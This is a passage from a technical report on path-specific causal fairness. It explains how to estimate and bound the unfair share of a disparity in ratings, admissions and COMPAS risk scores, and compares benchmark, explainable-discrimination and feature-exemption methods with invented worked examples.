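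In *The Mediation Formula*, Pearl (2011) explains why both figures can be correct. In an invented drug trial, treatment raises the recovery rate from 24% to 70%, partly by stimulating an enzyme. Without the drug's effect on the enzyme, treatment would raise recovery by 32 points instead of 46, so the path through the enzyme is necessary for about 30% of the effect. But stimulating the enzyme without giving the drug would raise recovery by only 3.5 points, so that path is sufficient for just over 7% of the effect.

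With the pass mark of 60, ending the bias and leaving the fair difference in place would raise women's pass rate by 15.0 points. If the bias were the only difference between the groups, it would lower women's pass rate by 19.1 points. An audit that may lead to a remedy should probably report 15.0, because that is the gain the remedy would produce. The higher figure would be more relevant if the fair difference were about to disappear, for instance because a training scheme was closing it.

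The usual regression shortcut of multiplying and adding coefficients gives neither figure. Pearl takes a linear model with coefficients of 0.5 on all three arrows and adds a threshold to the outcome. The shortcut gives a mediated share of one-third wherever the threshold is, but the necessary and sufficient shares both change with the threshold. So an audit should state whether u is a share of the gap in scores or the gap in pass rates and, if pass rates, which part the analyst removed first.

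### Why the data can't supply the share

It would be convenient to estimate u from the same data as the path's effect. A short proof shows that this is impossible. Let f be the fair influence of sex on the rating and g the unfair influence, so that

D = θ₀ + (f + g)A + ε

and the decision Y depends on A, D and other causes. Now pick any number t, and replace f with f + t and g with g − t. The sum f + g stays the same, so everyone keeps the same rating, and because Y depends on the rating itself, everyone also gets the same decision. The two versions of the model produce identical datasets, row by row. Any calculation that uses only A, D and Y must therefore give the same answer for both, although they have different unjustified shares.

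In the rating example, f + g is −10. The data are consistent with f = −10 and g = 0, with f = −6 and g = −4, and with f = 0 and g = −10. The unjustified share in these cases is 0, 0.4 and 1, respectively. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the total but no information about how it splits between f and g. Randomly assigning sex, if that were possible, would have the same limitation. The problem also arises without a linear model, because the dataset records only the final rating, not how much each influence contributed to it.

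The analyst may know the effect of the whole path exactly and still have no information about u. This problem is separate from the recanting witness problem, where the effect along a path isn't identifiable.

The share u may not even lie between 0 and 1. If women's work is 2 points better on average and raters take off 12, the gap is still 10 points, but the unfair part is larger than the gap and g/(f + g) is 1.2. If women's work were 4 points better and raters took off 4, there would be no gap and no share to calculate, but the raters would still be biased. It is therefore safer to estimate the unfair influence in rating points first, and convert it into a share only if both influences run in the same direction.

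### Evidence from outside the dataset

To separate f from g, the assessor needs evidence in which one of them changes and the other doesn't. Blind re-scoring of the same work can provide this, and so can a change in practice. Suppose a firm introduces anonymous assessment in some offices, and the rating gap there falls from 10 points to 6 while staying at 10 in the other offices. If nothing else changed at the same time, g is about −4. Researchers could also send raters identical work under men's and women's names.

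Evidence from another organisation needs more care, because it is unclear what should carry over. Suppose another firm found that 4 points of its 10-point gap came from biased raters, and the firm under assessment has a gap of 15. If biased raters take off about the same number of points at both firms, the unfair part is 4 and u is 0.27. If bias accounts for the same fraction of the gap at both firms, the unfair part is 6 and u is 0.4. I can't see a general reason to prefer either assumption, though similar rating forms and rater training at the two firms might support the first.

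Outside evidence also has sampling error. If the estimate is 4 points, plus or minus 1.5, u could be from 0.25 to 0.55, so the unfair part of the 5-point effect is between 1.25 and 2.75 points. The assessor should report that range alongside the central figure of 2 points.

Without such evidence, the assessor can still calculate how the result depends on the assumed bias. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives a procedure for doing this with standard fairness measures. The assessor draws the suspected measurement error in a causal graph, chooses a parameter for its strength, adds any other assumptions that seem justified, and calculates how far the fairness measure could be from its reported value. Demographic parity was the most robust to measurement bias. The most fragile measures were those based on predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are correct in each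 group.

For a partly fair path, the simplest version of this is a break-even share, the unjustified share u at which the verdict changes. If a regulator tolerates 3 points of unfair effect and the path's effect is 5 points, the break-even share is 0.6. People who disagree about whether u is 0.3 or 0.5 can then agree that the path passes, and anyone who thinks it fails has to argue that more than 60% of the effect is unjustified.

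### What the share implies for one rejected applicant

Suppose the pass mark is 60, and blind re-marking has established that 30.9% of women would pass without the bias, compared with 15.9% now. Of 1,000 women, 841 currently fail and 691 would fail without the bias. The unjustified share of 0.5 is not the probability that a woman who failed would have passed without the bias.

If the bias never helped anyone, 150 of the 841 women who failed, or about 18%, would have passed without it. But some raters may overcompensate and give women extra points. If the bias helps some women pass, it must make more of the others fail to produce the same totals. At the extreme, all 309 women who would pass without the bias fail now, and 159 others pass because of it. The chance that a woman who failed did so because of the bias would then be 309 out of 841, or 37%. The pass rates are consistent with any chance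 between 18% and 37%.

Statisticians call this chance the probability of necessity. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) writes it as

PN = P{Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1}

where X = 1 means that the person was exposed to the suspected cause, Y = 1 means that the harm occurred, and Y(0) is what would have happened without exposure. In this example, the exposure is the bias and the harm is failing. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain that frequency data generally can't identify such probabilities but can put bounds on them. The bounds may narrow to a single value under further assumptions, such as monotonicity, which here means that the bias never helps anyone pass.

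Courts have met a similar problem in product liability. In a 2004 case about silicone breast implants, a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk" to prove that the implants had caused a particular woman's cancer. The reasoning is that if exposure doubles the risk and never protects anyone, half of the exposed people who fall ill would have stayed well without it. In the pass-mark example, the bias raises the risk of failing from 69.1% to 84.1%, a factor of only 1.22. No woman could meet the doubling test with these group figures alone, even though women lost 150 places to the bias. Discrimination law has its own rules of proof, but judging by this arithmetic, group remedies will often be easier to justify than individual ones.

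A woman can use her own score to estimate whether she would have passed without the bias. If she scored 57 and the raters took 5 points from every woman, she would have scored 62 and passed. The corrected mediator also assumes a uniform deduction, because it applies the same group effect to everyone and keeps each person's ε fixed. Oneto and Chiappa explain that carrying information about an individual into the counterfactual world requires an explicit model of the unobserved randomness, which the average bias doesn't provide. Her rater may have taken off 10 points or none, so the best evidence about her case is a blind re-marking of her work.

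### Bounds on the path's effect

The calculation for the rejected women is a small version of the method Wu and colleagues use for effects that aren't identifiable. The four types here are women who pass with or without the bias, fail with or without it, pass only without it, or pass only with it.

Wu and colleagues define such types for every variable in the causal graph. Both the observed frequencies and the path's effect are sums of the unknown proportions of each type, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible effects. These bounds are as narrow as the data and the graph allow, and the method does not require relationships to be linear. Its weakness is that the number of types grows rapidly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has 4 types, but one with three such causes has 256. Wu and colleagues suggest that types may be necessary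 only for the variables that make the effect unidentifiable.

They also tested the method on a well-known dataset of income records for 65,123 people, divided into eight groups by age, education and marital status. They set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. By their rule, the effect of the protected attribute exceeds the tolerance in four groups, is within it in one, and remains uncertain in three. An earlier method left four groups uncertain. In the group where the verdict changed, the earlier method gave a range of 5 to 29 points and the new one gave 15 to 19.

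These bounds apply to the size of an effect and don't limit how much of it is unfair. If an assessor knows only that a partly fair path has an effect of 4 to 6 points and that u is between 0.25 and 0.55, the unfair part could be anything from 1 to 3.3 points.

### Hidden common causes

Wu and colleagues' method also works when a hidden factor influences several variables, but the bounds can then be too wide to be useful, as they were in one of the simulations. Narrowing them requires an assumption about how strongly the hidden factor influences those variables.

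Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, show how to make that assumption explicit. Their example is a model that predicts prison sentences from race, the offence and criminal history, using data that omit the defendant's housing, family background and birthplace. Their sensitivity parameter, Γ, limits how much the distribution of the hidden factors can differ between people who have a given value of the protected attribute and people hypothetically assigned that value. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding, and higher values allow for more.

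The method first rewrites each effect so that every term involves changing only one thing. It then estimates the terms that the data can identify, finds the largest and smallest possible values of the others for the chosen Γ, and combines the results into separate bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious effect is the part of the group difference that doesn't come through a causal path.

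They also train prediction models to keep the worst case within a limit. On one artificial dataset with hidden confounding, three models had the following average bounds over five runs:

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fairness constraint that assumes no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fairness constraint that allows for hidden confounding | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

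Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from adding a fairness constraint, and allowing for hidden confounding added a little. It made more difference to the direct effect, although the second model's results for that effect varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.05).

The bounds contained the true effect as long as Γ was large enough. Researchers know how much confounding they put into an artificial dataset, but an auditor has to choose Γ from knowledge of the subject or rules of thumb. Like u, Γ therefore depends on judgement from outside the dataset.

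Schröder and colleagues then used a survey of American prisoners to predict sentences for drug offences. The ordinary model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the constrained model predicted similar sentences for both. The researchers attribute the original difference to historical bias and consider it unfair. Their constraint also covers the indirect effect, so it treats the path from race through the prisoner's history as wholly unfair. Someone who thought that path was partly fair would want the model to keep some of the difference.

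Their setup covers hidden factors that link the protected attribute to the decision, to the mediator or to other observed characteristics. It doesn't include a hidden factor that influences both the mediator and the decision, which is a common worry with performance ratings. Suppose managers and the promotion panel both see feedback from clients that is missing from the dataset. Good feedback raises the rating and also raises the chance of promotion directly, so a regression will give the rating credit for some of the work that the feedback did. The estimated weight of 0.5 might really be 0.3. Other omissions could push the estimate the other way, so suppose the assessor considers anything from 0.3 to 0.6 plausible. With a 10-point rating gap, the unfair part of the effect would be:

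| Unjustified share | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.75 | 3.3 |

An audit should publish a table like this one, not just the 2.0 in the middle. The Alan Turing Institute's practitioner guide, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, warns that an assessment using the wrong causal graph can certify an unfair model with no internal sign of the error, and that compliance documents rarely mention this uncertainty. If the regulator's limit is 3 points, only the combination of the highest weight and the highest share exceeds it. The assessor could settle the verdict by obtaining the client feedback and showing that the weight is at most 0.5, or by re-scoring more of the work and showing that u is at most 0.5.

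## Measuring against a benchmark instead of a chosen share

So far, correcting part of a mixed path has required a value for the unjustified share u, taken from a moral standard or from evidence such as blind re-scoring. Two families of methods can divide a disparity without this value. In benchmark methods, the protected attribute may influence the prediction along an allowed path as much as it influences the actual outcome along that path. In feature methods, any part of the gap that approved features can account for counts as justified. Someone still has to approve the paths or features.

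### The real-world benchmark

Earlier path-specific methods required the effect along disallowed paths to be zero and set no limit on the others. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim argue in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that allowed paths need a limit too. With Y for the actual outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, they require that, for each allowed path,

effect of A on Ŷ along the path = effect of A on Y along the path

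They call this causal predictive parity. Suppose saleswomen at a company have less experience than salesmen on average, and sell 3 fewer units a month because of it. If the path through experience is allowed, a model of sales should predict 3 fewer units a month for women along that path. Predicting 5 fewer would exaggerate the difference.

The idea comes from predictive parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same average outcome whatever their group. Suppose a woman and a man are both predicted to sell 50 units. If the model has taken the 3-unit effect of sex into account, her other characteristics must be worth 3 units more than his, which offsets the effect and gives them the same expected sales. If the model had ignored the effect, women would sell 3 fewer units on average than men with the same prediction. Predictive parity therefore depends on the prediction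 including the real effect of A. Causal predictive parity applies that requirement to one path at a time.

In an audit, the assessor marks the direct, indirect and spurious effects as allowed or disallowed. A disallowed effect on the prediction must be zero, and an allowed one must match the corresponding effect on the outcome. Disallowing all three leads to demographic parity, and allowing all three leads to predictive parity. No predictor can satisfy both criteria unless the outcome is unrelated to A. Plečko and Bareinboim present the two criteria as ends of a spectrum, where a model's proper position depends on which paths are allowed. Because each path is either allowed or disallowed as a whole, the spectrum cannot represent a single path that is 60% justified.

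### What a cut-off adds

A score can meet the benchmark and still lead to decisions that don't. *Mind the Gap*, by the same two researchers, gives the hypothetical example of a company automating its hiring. In the last round, human managers hired 49% of women and 51% of men. If the model's only input is each applicant's sex, its best score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, which reproduces the 2-point gap. If the company then hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women, and the gap grows from 2 points to 100.

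The margin complement measures what the cut-off did to each person:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

Here S is the score, t is the cut-off, and 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 for people who reach the cut-off and 0 for everyone else. The margin complement is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The difference is 0.98, the 98 points that the cut-off added. *Mind the Gap* proves that the gap in decisions can be divided this way along each path separately. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If it were 0.4, this company would hire everybody, and there would be no gap in decisions.

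Weak and strong business necessity differ in whether an allowed path may include the extra gap that a cut-off creates. Suppose 50% of women and 70% of men have a doctorate, and managers have always hired 70% of applicants with one and 10% of those without, whatever their sex. They have therefore hired 40% of women and 52% of men. A score that accurately predicts these decisions reproduces the 12-point gap, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects everyone with a doctorate and nobody else, so the company now hires 50% of women and 70% of men. If the path through the doctorate satisfies strong necessity, the whole 20-point gap is allowed. If it satisfies only weak necessity, the original 12 points are allowed but the 8 points added by the cut-off are not. The company could comply by hiring each applicant with a probability equal to their score, though few employers would want to choose staff at random.

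Neither version accounts for why fewer women have doctorates. If a quarter of the difference in doctorates arose because universities discouraged women, then 3 of the 12 points are unjust, but weak and strong necessity both allow them.

### Two audits of COMPAS

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to the COMPAS data from Broward County. They imagined a court ruling that predictions may reflect differences in age and sex between racial groups (the spurious effect), but not the direct effect of race or its indirect effect through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. They also built a replacement model to satisfy the ruling.

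The table gives each effect in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive figures mean more reoffending, or more predicted reoffending, among non-white defendants. (The paper measures the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, so their signs are reversed here.)

| Effect | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
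| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |

Northpointe's predictions fail the test for the direct path, where race raises predicted reoffending by 6 points but has no detectable effect on recorded reoffending. They also fail the test for the indirect path, because the imagined ruling requires an effect of zero. They pass the test for the spurious effect, since 3.75 is not statistically distinguishable from 3.17. The replacement model passes all three tests.

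The paper acknowledges that the choice of allowed paths was arbitrary. If the court had allowed the indirect path, Northpointe's effect of 7.73 points would be 2.67 points above the benchmark of 5.06. If the two estimates were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2 points, so the predictions would probably still fail. But both estimates come from the same defendants, so a proper test would need to account for how they vary together.

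*Mind the Gap* describes a second audit, in which the court has allowed both the indirect and spurious effects. There is again a direct effect on Northpointe's score but not on the outcome, and a small minority of defendants account for most of it. The spurious effect on the score again matches the one on the outcome. The paper reports a smaller indirect effect on the score than on the outcome and finds no concerning violation. This seems to conflict with the earlier audit, where the indirect effect was larger on the predictions than on the outcome. The papers may have analysed different versions of Northpointe's output, and an assessor would need to check this before relying on either result.

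The second audit also examined a 50% cut-off, above which the court would detain a defendant. The cut-off contributed noticeably to all three effects. Its contribution to the direct effect is another violation. The verdict on the other two depends on whether the court meant weak or strong necessity, which the imagined ruling left open. A regulator who allows a path should therefore say whether this covers the score alone or the decision as well.

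### When the benchmark is itself partly unjust

*Mind the Gap* also proves that, if there are no hidden common causes, the protected attribute has the same effect on the most accurate possible score as on the outcome, along every path. A developer can therefore meet the benchmark on an allowed path by predicting the records as well as possible. If the records contain the results of injustice, an accurate model will reproduce them and still meet the benchmark.

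In the invented admissions figures, with past admissions as the outcome, the benchmark for the department path is 12 points whether teachers' steering explains none of the effect, 4.8 points of it, or all of it. Allowing the path amounts to setting u at 0 and disallowing it amounts to setting u at 1, so the benchmark avoids an argument about percentages only by excluding every value in between.

Plečko and Bareinboim recognise that the benchmark can be unjust. They describe the 5.06-point indirect effect on recorded reoffending as "indicating a bias in the current real world". This bias did no harm in their audit because the imagined court had disallowed the path, but if the court had allowed it, the 5.06 points would have become the target.

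Biased arrest records can add a further injustice. Suppose uneven policing accounts for 2 of the 5.06 points of recorded reoffending. The benchmark should then be 3.06, and Northpointe's excess would be 4.67 points instead of 2.67. The audit can't detect this bias because it has no other measure of reoffending to compare with the records.

Requiring an exact match can also fail a model for having no indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim audited a model that predicts whether American government employees earn above the median. Gender had an indirect effect on actual pay, through family status, education and type of work, but no statistically detectable indirect effect on the model's predictions. They had disallowed that path, so the model passed this part of the audit. If they had allowed it, a model with no indirect effect would have failed for not reproducing the real difference. Failing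 such a model makes sense if its purpose is to forecast pay accurately, but less sense if it is used to set salaries, because some of the difference may come from employers steering women into lower-paid work.

For a partly fair path, the benchmark is more useful as a ceiling, because the justified effect can't be larger than the real one, whatever value between 0 and 1 someone chooses for u. If prior offences and the other mediators raise recorded reoffending by 5.06 points and predictions by 7.73, people who disagree about u can still agree that the extra 2.67 points need another explanation. An assessor with an estimate of u could lower the ceiling to (1 − u) times the real effect, or about 3 points if u = 0.4. This again requires a chosen share, and it assumes that the fair and unfair influences act in the same direction.

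### Explainable discrimination

Feature methods began with a concern about overcorrecting for gaps between groups. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an income dataset in which women work an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A model that gave both groups the same average income would assign men lower incomes than women for the same hours. The paper therefore divides the gap between groups into an explainable part and a part it calls bad discrimination, and removes only the latter.

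The example is a university with two programmes. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science. For 1,000 men, the numbers are reversed.

| | Medicine | Computer science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's acceptance rate | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| Men's acceptance rate | 25% | 45% | 41% |
| Average of the two rates | 20% | 40% | |

To find the explainable part of the 22-point gap, the analyst asks what would happen if each programme accepted men and women at the same rate. Using the averages in the last row, the university would accept 24% of women and 36% of men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 are bad discrimination. In general, with eᵢ for each value of the explanatory feature,

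explainable part = Σ [P(eᵢ | man) − P(eᵢ | woman)] × P*(accepted | eᵢ)

where P* is the average of men's and women's acceptance rates at that value.

Žliobaitė and colleagues say that no single rate is the correct choice for P*, so the average is only one option. They reject each programme's pooled rate (17% for medicine and 43% for computer science) because bias against women lowers it most where women are the majority, which makes medicine look more selective than it is. Pooled rates would raise the explainable part to 15.6 points and reduce the bad part to 6.4. Although the method avoids choosing a share, it still requires a judgement about what equal treatment would have looked like.

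In this report's invented admissions figures, the average admission rates are 55% in the easier department and 20% in the harder one. The explainable part is then 0.4 × 35 = 14 of the 19 points, leaving 5 as bad discrimination. The 14 points are halfway between the 12 and 16 given by the two definitions of the indirect effect. The result differs from the earlier 12 because the explainable part is defined differently, regardless of whether anyone steered women towards the harder department.

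Žliobaitė and colleagues' method leaves out steering because they require a law or an expert to choose the explanatory feature and assume that all the bad discrimination in the historical data is direct. In their income data, being a husband or a wife would explain much of the gap between men and women, but they doubt that it should count as an explanation because it is so close to gender itself. Working hours seem to them a valid reason for a difference in pay. Neither example covers a feature that is a good explanation for only part of the gap, such as hours that some women keep short by choice and others because their employer refuses them more.

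Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) developed the method in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, and *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) still gives the same formula. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) classes it as a conditional measure, which counts only the unexplained difference between groups as discrimination.

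### Exempt and non-exempt disparity

In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) combine this approach with causal reasoning. They divide the inputs to a decision into critical features, which the job requires, and general features, which may improve accuracy but must not add disparity. In hiring a software engineer, for example, a coding test might be a critical feature and an aptitude test a general one. They exempt the disparity that the critical features account for and treat the rest as non-exempt.

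They measure disparity in bits. One bit is the information needed to tell which of two equally common groups a person belongs to. Total disparity is zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on anyone's decision, even through a critical feature. They then set out six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have:

- It is zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision.
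- It is above zero if the decision reveals something about the attribute that the critical features don't.
- It detects masked disparity, which is unequal treatment that cancels out in the group averages. It is zero, however, if the critical features fully account for the attribute's influence.
- It equals the total disparity if no feature is critical.
- It never rises when a general feature becomes critical.
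- It is zero if every feature is critical.

A path-specific effect doesn't have all of these properties, as one of their examples shows. Suppose an applicant's ability is either 0 or 1, and both values are equally common among men and women. The aptitude score equals ability, and the coding score equals ability plus one point for men. Gender can't be inferred from the aptitude score alone, and a coding score of 1 could belong to an able woman or a less able man. But subtracting the aptitude score from the coding score gives 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, so an employer who hires only applicants with a difference of 1 hires all the men and none of the women.

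The only causal path from gender to this decision runs through the coding test. If that path is allowed, a path-specific audit finds no discrimination. Dutta and colleagues argue that the disparity can't be attributed to the coding test alone, because the employer also needed the aptitude score to identify the women. In a stricter version of the problem, neither feature is related to gender on its own, and gender can be inferred only from both together.

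Their own measure does have all six properties. With X_c for the critical features and U for the hidden factors that the protected attribute doesn't influence, such as ability, it is

non-exempt disparity = min Uni((A, U₁) : (Ŷ, U₂) | X_c)

Uni stands for unique information, here the information about A and U₁ that is in Ŷ and U₂ but not in the critical features. The analyst calculates it for every way of dividing U into U₁ and U₂, then takes the smallest value.

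For the two tests, the total disparity is 1 bit, and the formula gives a non-exempt disparity of half a bit. The other half is exempt because the coding test alone reveals the gender of half the applicants, as only women score 0 and only men score 2. The non-exempt half should not be used as an unjustified share of 0.5, because the exempt half measures how much the critical feature reveals about gender, not how much of the decision could be justified. The employer hired purely by gender, and most people would call the whole disparity unfair.

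### Why observed data are not enough

The measure requires the full causal model, including hidden factors such as ability. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from observed data alone can have all six properties. The proof uses two situations that produce identical data. In both, a company shows a job advertisement to men with high test scores and women with low ones. The test score is a critical feature and sex is a general one. The four kinds of applicant below are equally common.

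| Applicant | Sees the advertisement | Ability if the test is accurate | Ability if the test is reversed for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high score | Yes | High | High |
| Man, low score | No | Low | Low |
| Woman, high score | No | High | Low |
| Woman, low score | Yes | Low | High |

If the test is accurate, the company hides the advertisement from able women and shows it to less able ones. Half of men and half of women see it, so the group averages are equal, but every applicant would have had the opposite result as a member of the other sex. This is masked disparity, and the measure should be above zero. If the test is reversed for women, the company has corrected for the fault, and the advertisement reaches exactly the able applicants. Changing someone's sex would change their score but not whether they saw the advertisement, so the measure should be zero. A formula that uses only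 sex, scores and decisions must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

A more realistic bias than a complete reversal of the test can also mislead a measure that compares people with equal scores. Suppose the employer ignores the coding test that gives men an extra point and hires on code samples that reveal true ability. Among applicants with a coding score of 1, all the women are able and none of the men are, so the employer hires all of those women and none of those men. A conditional measure indicates discrimination against men, although no hiring decision depends on the applicant's sex. Explainable discrimination has the same weakness, because it also compares men and women within each value of the explanatory feature.

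Dutta and colleagues suggest substitutes that auditors can calculate from observed data. The unique information in the decision alone, Uni(A : Ŷ | X_c), avoids the false alarm over the code samples but misses masked disparity like that in the advertisement. Conditional dependence detects the masking in that case but gives the false alarm, so an auditor has to decide which error would be worse.

Outsiders can learn even less when they can't run the model or when people adjust its results. In *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) measure the information about the protected attribute that a feature shares with the final decision, which they call the feature's "potential" contribution. If two course grades are always identical and the university uses only one, both have the same potential contribution. An auditor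 can use this measure to help choose which features to investigate, but not to determine which grade the university used or how much of its influence was fair.

Dividing features into critical and general still leaves each feature wholly exempt or wholly non-exempt. In another of the 2020 paper's examples, an employer uses an unbiased aptitude test together with a coding test on which one sex scores higher. Because the coding test is critical, the non-exempt disparity is zero. The paper notes that such a difference in scores could come from a historical lack of opportunities. Exempting the test therefore also exempts the effects of that lack of opportunities and any bias in how the examiners marked the test.

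### The same tainted rating under each method

The earlier performance rating example makes the methods easier to compare. Women's ratings are 10 points lower on average, and the managers' bias accounts for 4 of those points. Each rating point adds 0.5 promotion points, so women lose an average of 5 promotion points, 2 of them unfairly.

If the benchmark is past promotion scores, and the firm has always used ratings this way, the path's effect on the outcome is also 5 points. An assessor who allows the path counts all 5 as justified.

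Predicting an outcome free of the managers' bias does not necessarily solve this. Suppose the firm predicts next year's sales, and that sales depend only on the quality of someone's work, at 0.5 units per point. Blind scores measure quality exactly, and women's are 6 points lower on average, so women sell 3 units less on average. But a regression of sales on sex and the managers' ratings splits this gap into two opposing effects. Each rating point is associated with 0.5 units of sales, so the path through the rating appears to lower women's sales by 5 units. Because managers underrated them, women also sell 2 units more than men with the same rating, and this appears as a direct effect in women's favour.

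An assessor who allows the rating path and disallows the direct one will therefore require the model to predict sales 5 units lower for women, although they sell only 3 units less. Allowing both paths would give the correct 3-unit gap, but the model would then have to add 2 units to a woman's prediction because of her sex, which anti-discrimination law may not permit. The causal graph is wrong because ratings don't cause sales. The quality of the work is a hidden common cause of both, and the benchmark method assumes there are no such causes. An assessor who has only the ratings can't add quality to the graph.

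For explainable discrimination, the result depends on which feature the assessor chooses. If the assessor chooses the manager's rating, the whole 5-point gap in promotion scores is explainable. With the blind score, 6 × 0.5 = 3 points are explainable and the other 2 are bad discrimination.

| Method | Justified | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen share, u = 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Benchmark from past promotion scores, rating path allowed | 5 | 0 |
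| Benchmark from past promotion scores, rating path disallowed | 0 | 5 |
| Explainable discrimination, manager's rating as the explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Explainable discrimination, blind score as the explanation | 3 | 2 |

Dutta and colleagues' measure follows the same pattern, but it is left out of this table because it is in bits. The non-exempt disparity is zero when the manager's rating is a critical feature, but above zero when the blind score is the critical feature and the rating is a general one, because the rating contains information about sex that the blind score doesn't.

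The feature method gives the same values as the chosen share, 3 and 2, only when it uses the blind scores, which are also the evidence for u = 0.4. An assessor who has the blind scores can use either method. Without them, neither a benchmark nor a list of approved features can separate the managers' bias from real differences in the work.

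## Building a predictor that keeps only the justified part

Suppose the firm in the performance rating example wants a model to calculate its promotion scores. With 40% of the 10-point rating gap due to managers' bias, the path through the rating should lower women's scores by 3 points instead of 5. The present effect is −10 × 0.5, the rating gap times the weight on ratings, and the developer can get to −3 by changing either one:

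- Cut the weight on ratings to 0.3: −10 × 0.3 = −3
- Add 4 points to every woman's rating: −6 × 0.5 = −3

### Cutting the weight or correcting the rating

The two models have the same effect on the average woman but treat individuals differently. Two women with ratings of 62 and 82 were originally 10 promotion points apart. Cutting the weight on ratings reduces their gap to 6 points, although the bias did not cause the gap. The gap between two men with those ratings also falls to 6. Adding 4 points to women's ratings keeps both gaps at 10.

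Cutting the rating's weight may not help women get promoted. If the rating is the only input, the cut multiplies every score by 0.6 and changes nobody's rank, so a firm that promotes its top 20 people will promote the same 20. The correction, by contrast, moves a woman rated 62 ahead of a man rated 65, because her rating now counts as 66.

If the model has other inputs, cutting the weight on the rating makes them matter more. Before the cut, a woman with a rating of 70 and 20 points for experience outscored a woman with a rating of 60 and 24 points for experience, 55 to 54. After the cut, she scores lower, 41 to 42. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, propose preserving the order of individuals within each protected group as a fairness goal. Adding the same amount to every woman's rating always preserves the order among women.

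Cutting the weight also loses more information than the correction does. Suppose the firm has equal numbers of men and women, ratings have a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and both models keep the overall average score unchanged. The mean squared change in scores is then 1 for the correction and 5 for the weight cut. The extra 4 comes entirely from shrinking differences between people of the same sex.

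Reducing the weight is still the right repair when the weight itself is excessive, because an excessive weight also makes the differences within each group too large.

The correction uses sex explicitly, which may be unlawful even when the purpose is to undo discrimination. It can also fail a path-specific audit. The corrected score is 0.5 × rating, plus 2 points for women, so an audit that treats the manager's rating as the mediator will find an indirect effect of −5 and a direct effect of +2 in women's favour. A rule that the direct effect must be zero would therefore forbid the correction and encourage the developer to cut the weight instead. Using blind scores for everyone avoids both problems. Women's blind scores are 6 points lower than men's on average, the weight stays at 0.5, and the model doesn't need to know anyone's sex.

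A flat correction also assumes that the bias took 4 points from every woman. Data often can't support such an assumption. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows this with an example that carries over to ratings. If the ratings people would get as women and as men are perfectly correlated, a woman rated 10 points above the women's average would be rated 10 points above the men's average as a man. If the correlation is 0.5, her expected rating as a man would be only 5 points above the men's average, with a standard deviation of 8.7. As with education in the two hiring populations, no experiment could reveal the correlation.

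Predictions can have the same distribution in both groups without matching what each person would have received in the other group. Silva uses this point against Rosenblatt and Witter, who argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity. Individual effects are easier to check when the bias comes from raters, because blind re-marking gives two scores for the same work. The firm can then see whether most women lost about 4 points or whether half lost 8 and half lost none.

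### Justified effects and tolerated effects

A model with an effect of 3 points might also pass an audit because the auditor tolerates a small amount of unfairness. In *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) claim discrimination only if the effect along a path exceeds a threshold τ, which the user sets "depending on the law". They check the effect in both directions. The bounds that Nabi and Shpitser place on a disallowed effect have a similar purpose.

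Unlike a justified share, a tolerance treats none of the effect as fair, so with τ = 3 a model with no effect also passes. A tolerance also stays fixed when the justified effect changes. If the rating gap doubles to 20 points and bias still explains 40% of it, the justified effect rises to 6 points, but the tolerance remains 3.

Nabi and Shpitser's bounds can express a target as well as a tolerance. A developer who wants to keep 3 points could set the bounds at 2.5 and 3.5, which gives a target of 3 with a tolerance of half a point either way.

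The bounds apply to the average effect, so they don't settle whether to cut the weight or correct the rating. New applicants pose another problem because the fitted model describes a "fair world", while their records come from the unfair one and already contain its effects, as *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains. Nabi and Shpitser therefore propose mapping each new record into the fair world before making a prediction.

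### The most accurate predictor under a constraint

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* works out which predictor has the smallest error among all those with no unfair effect. For mean squared error, the answer is an adjustment to the best unconstrained predictor:

Ŷ\*(z) = Ŷ₀(z) − Θ × D(z) / σ²

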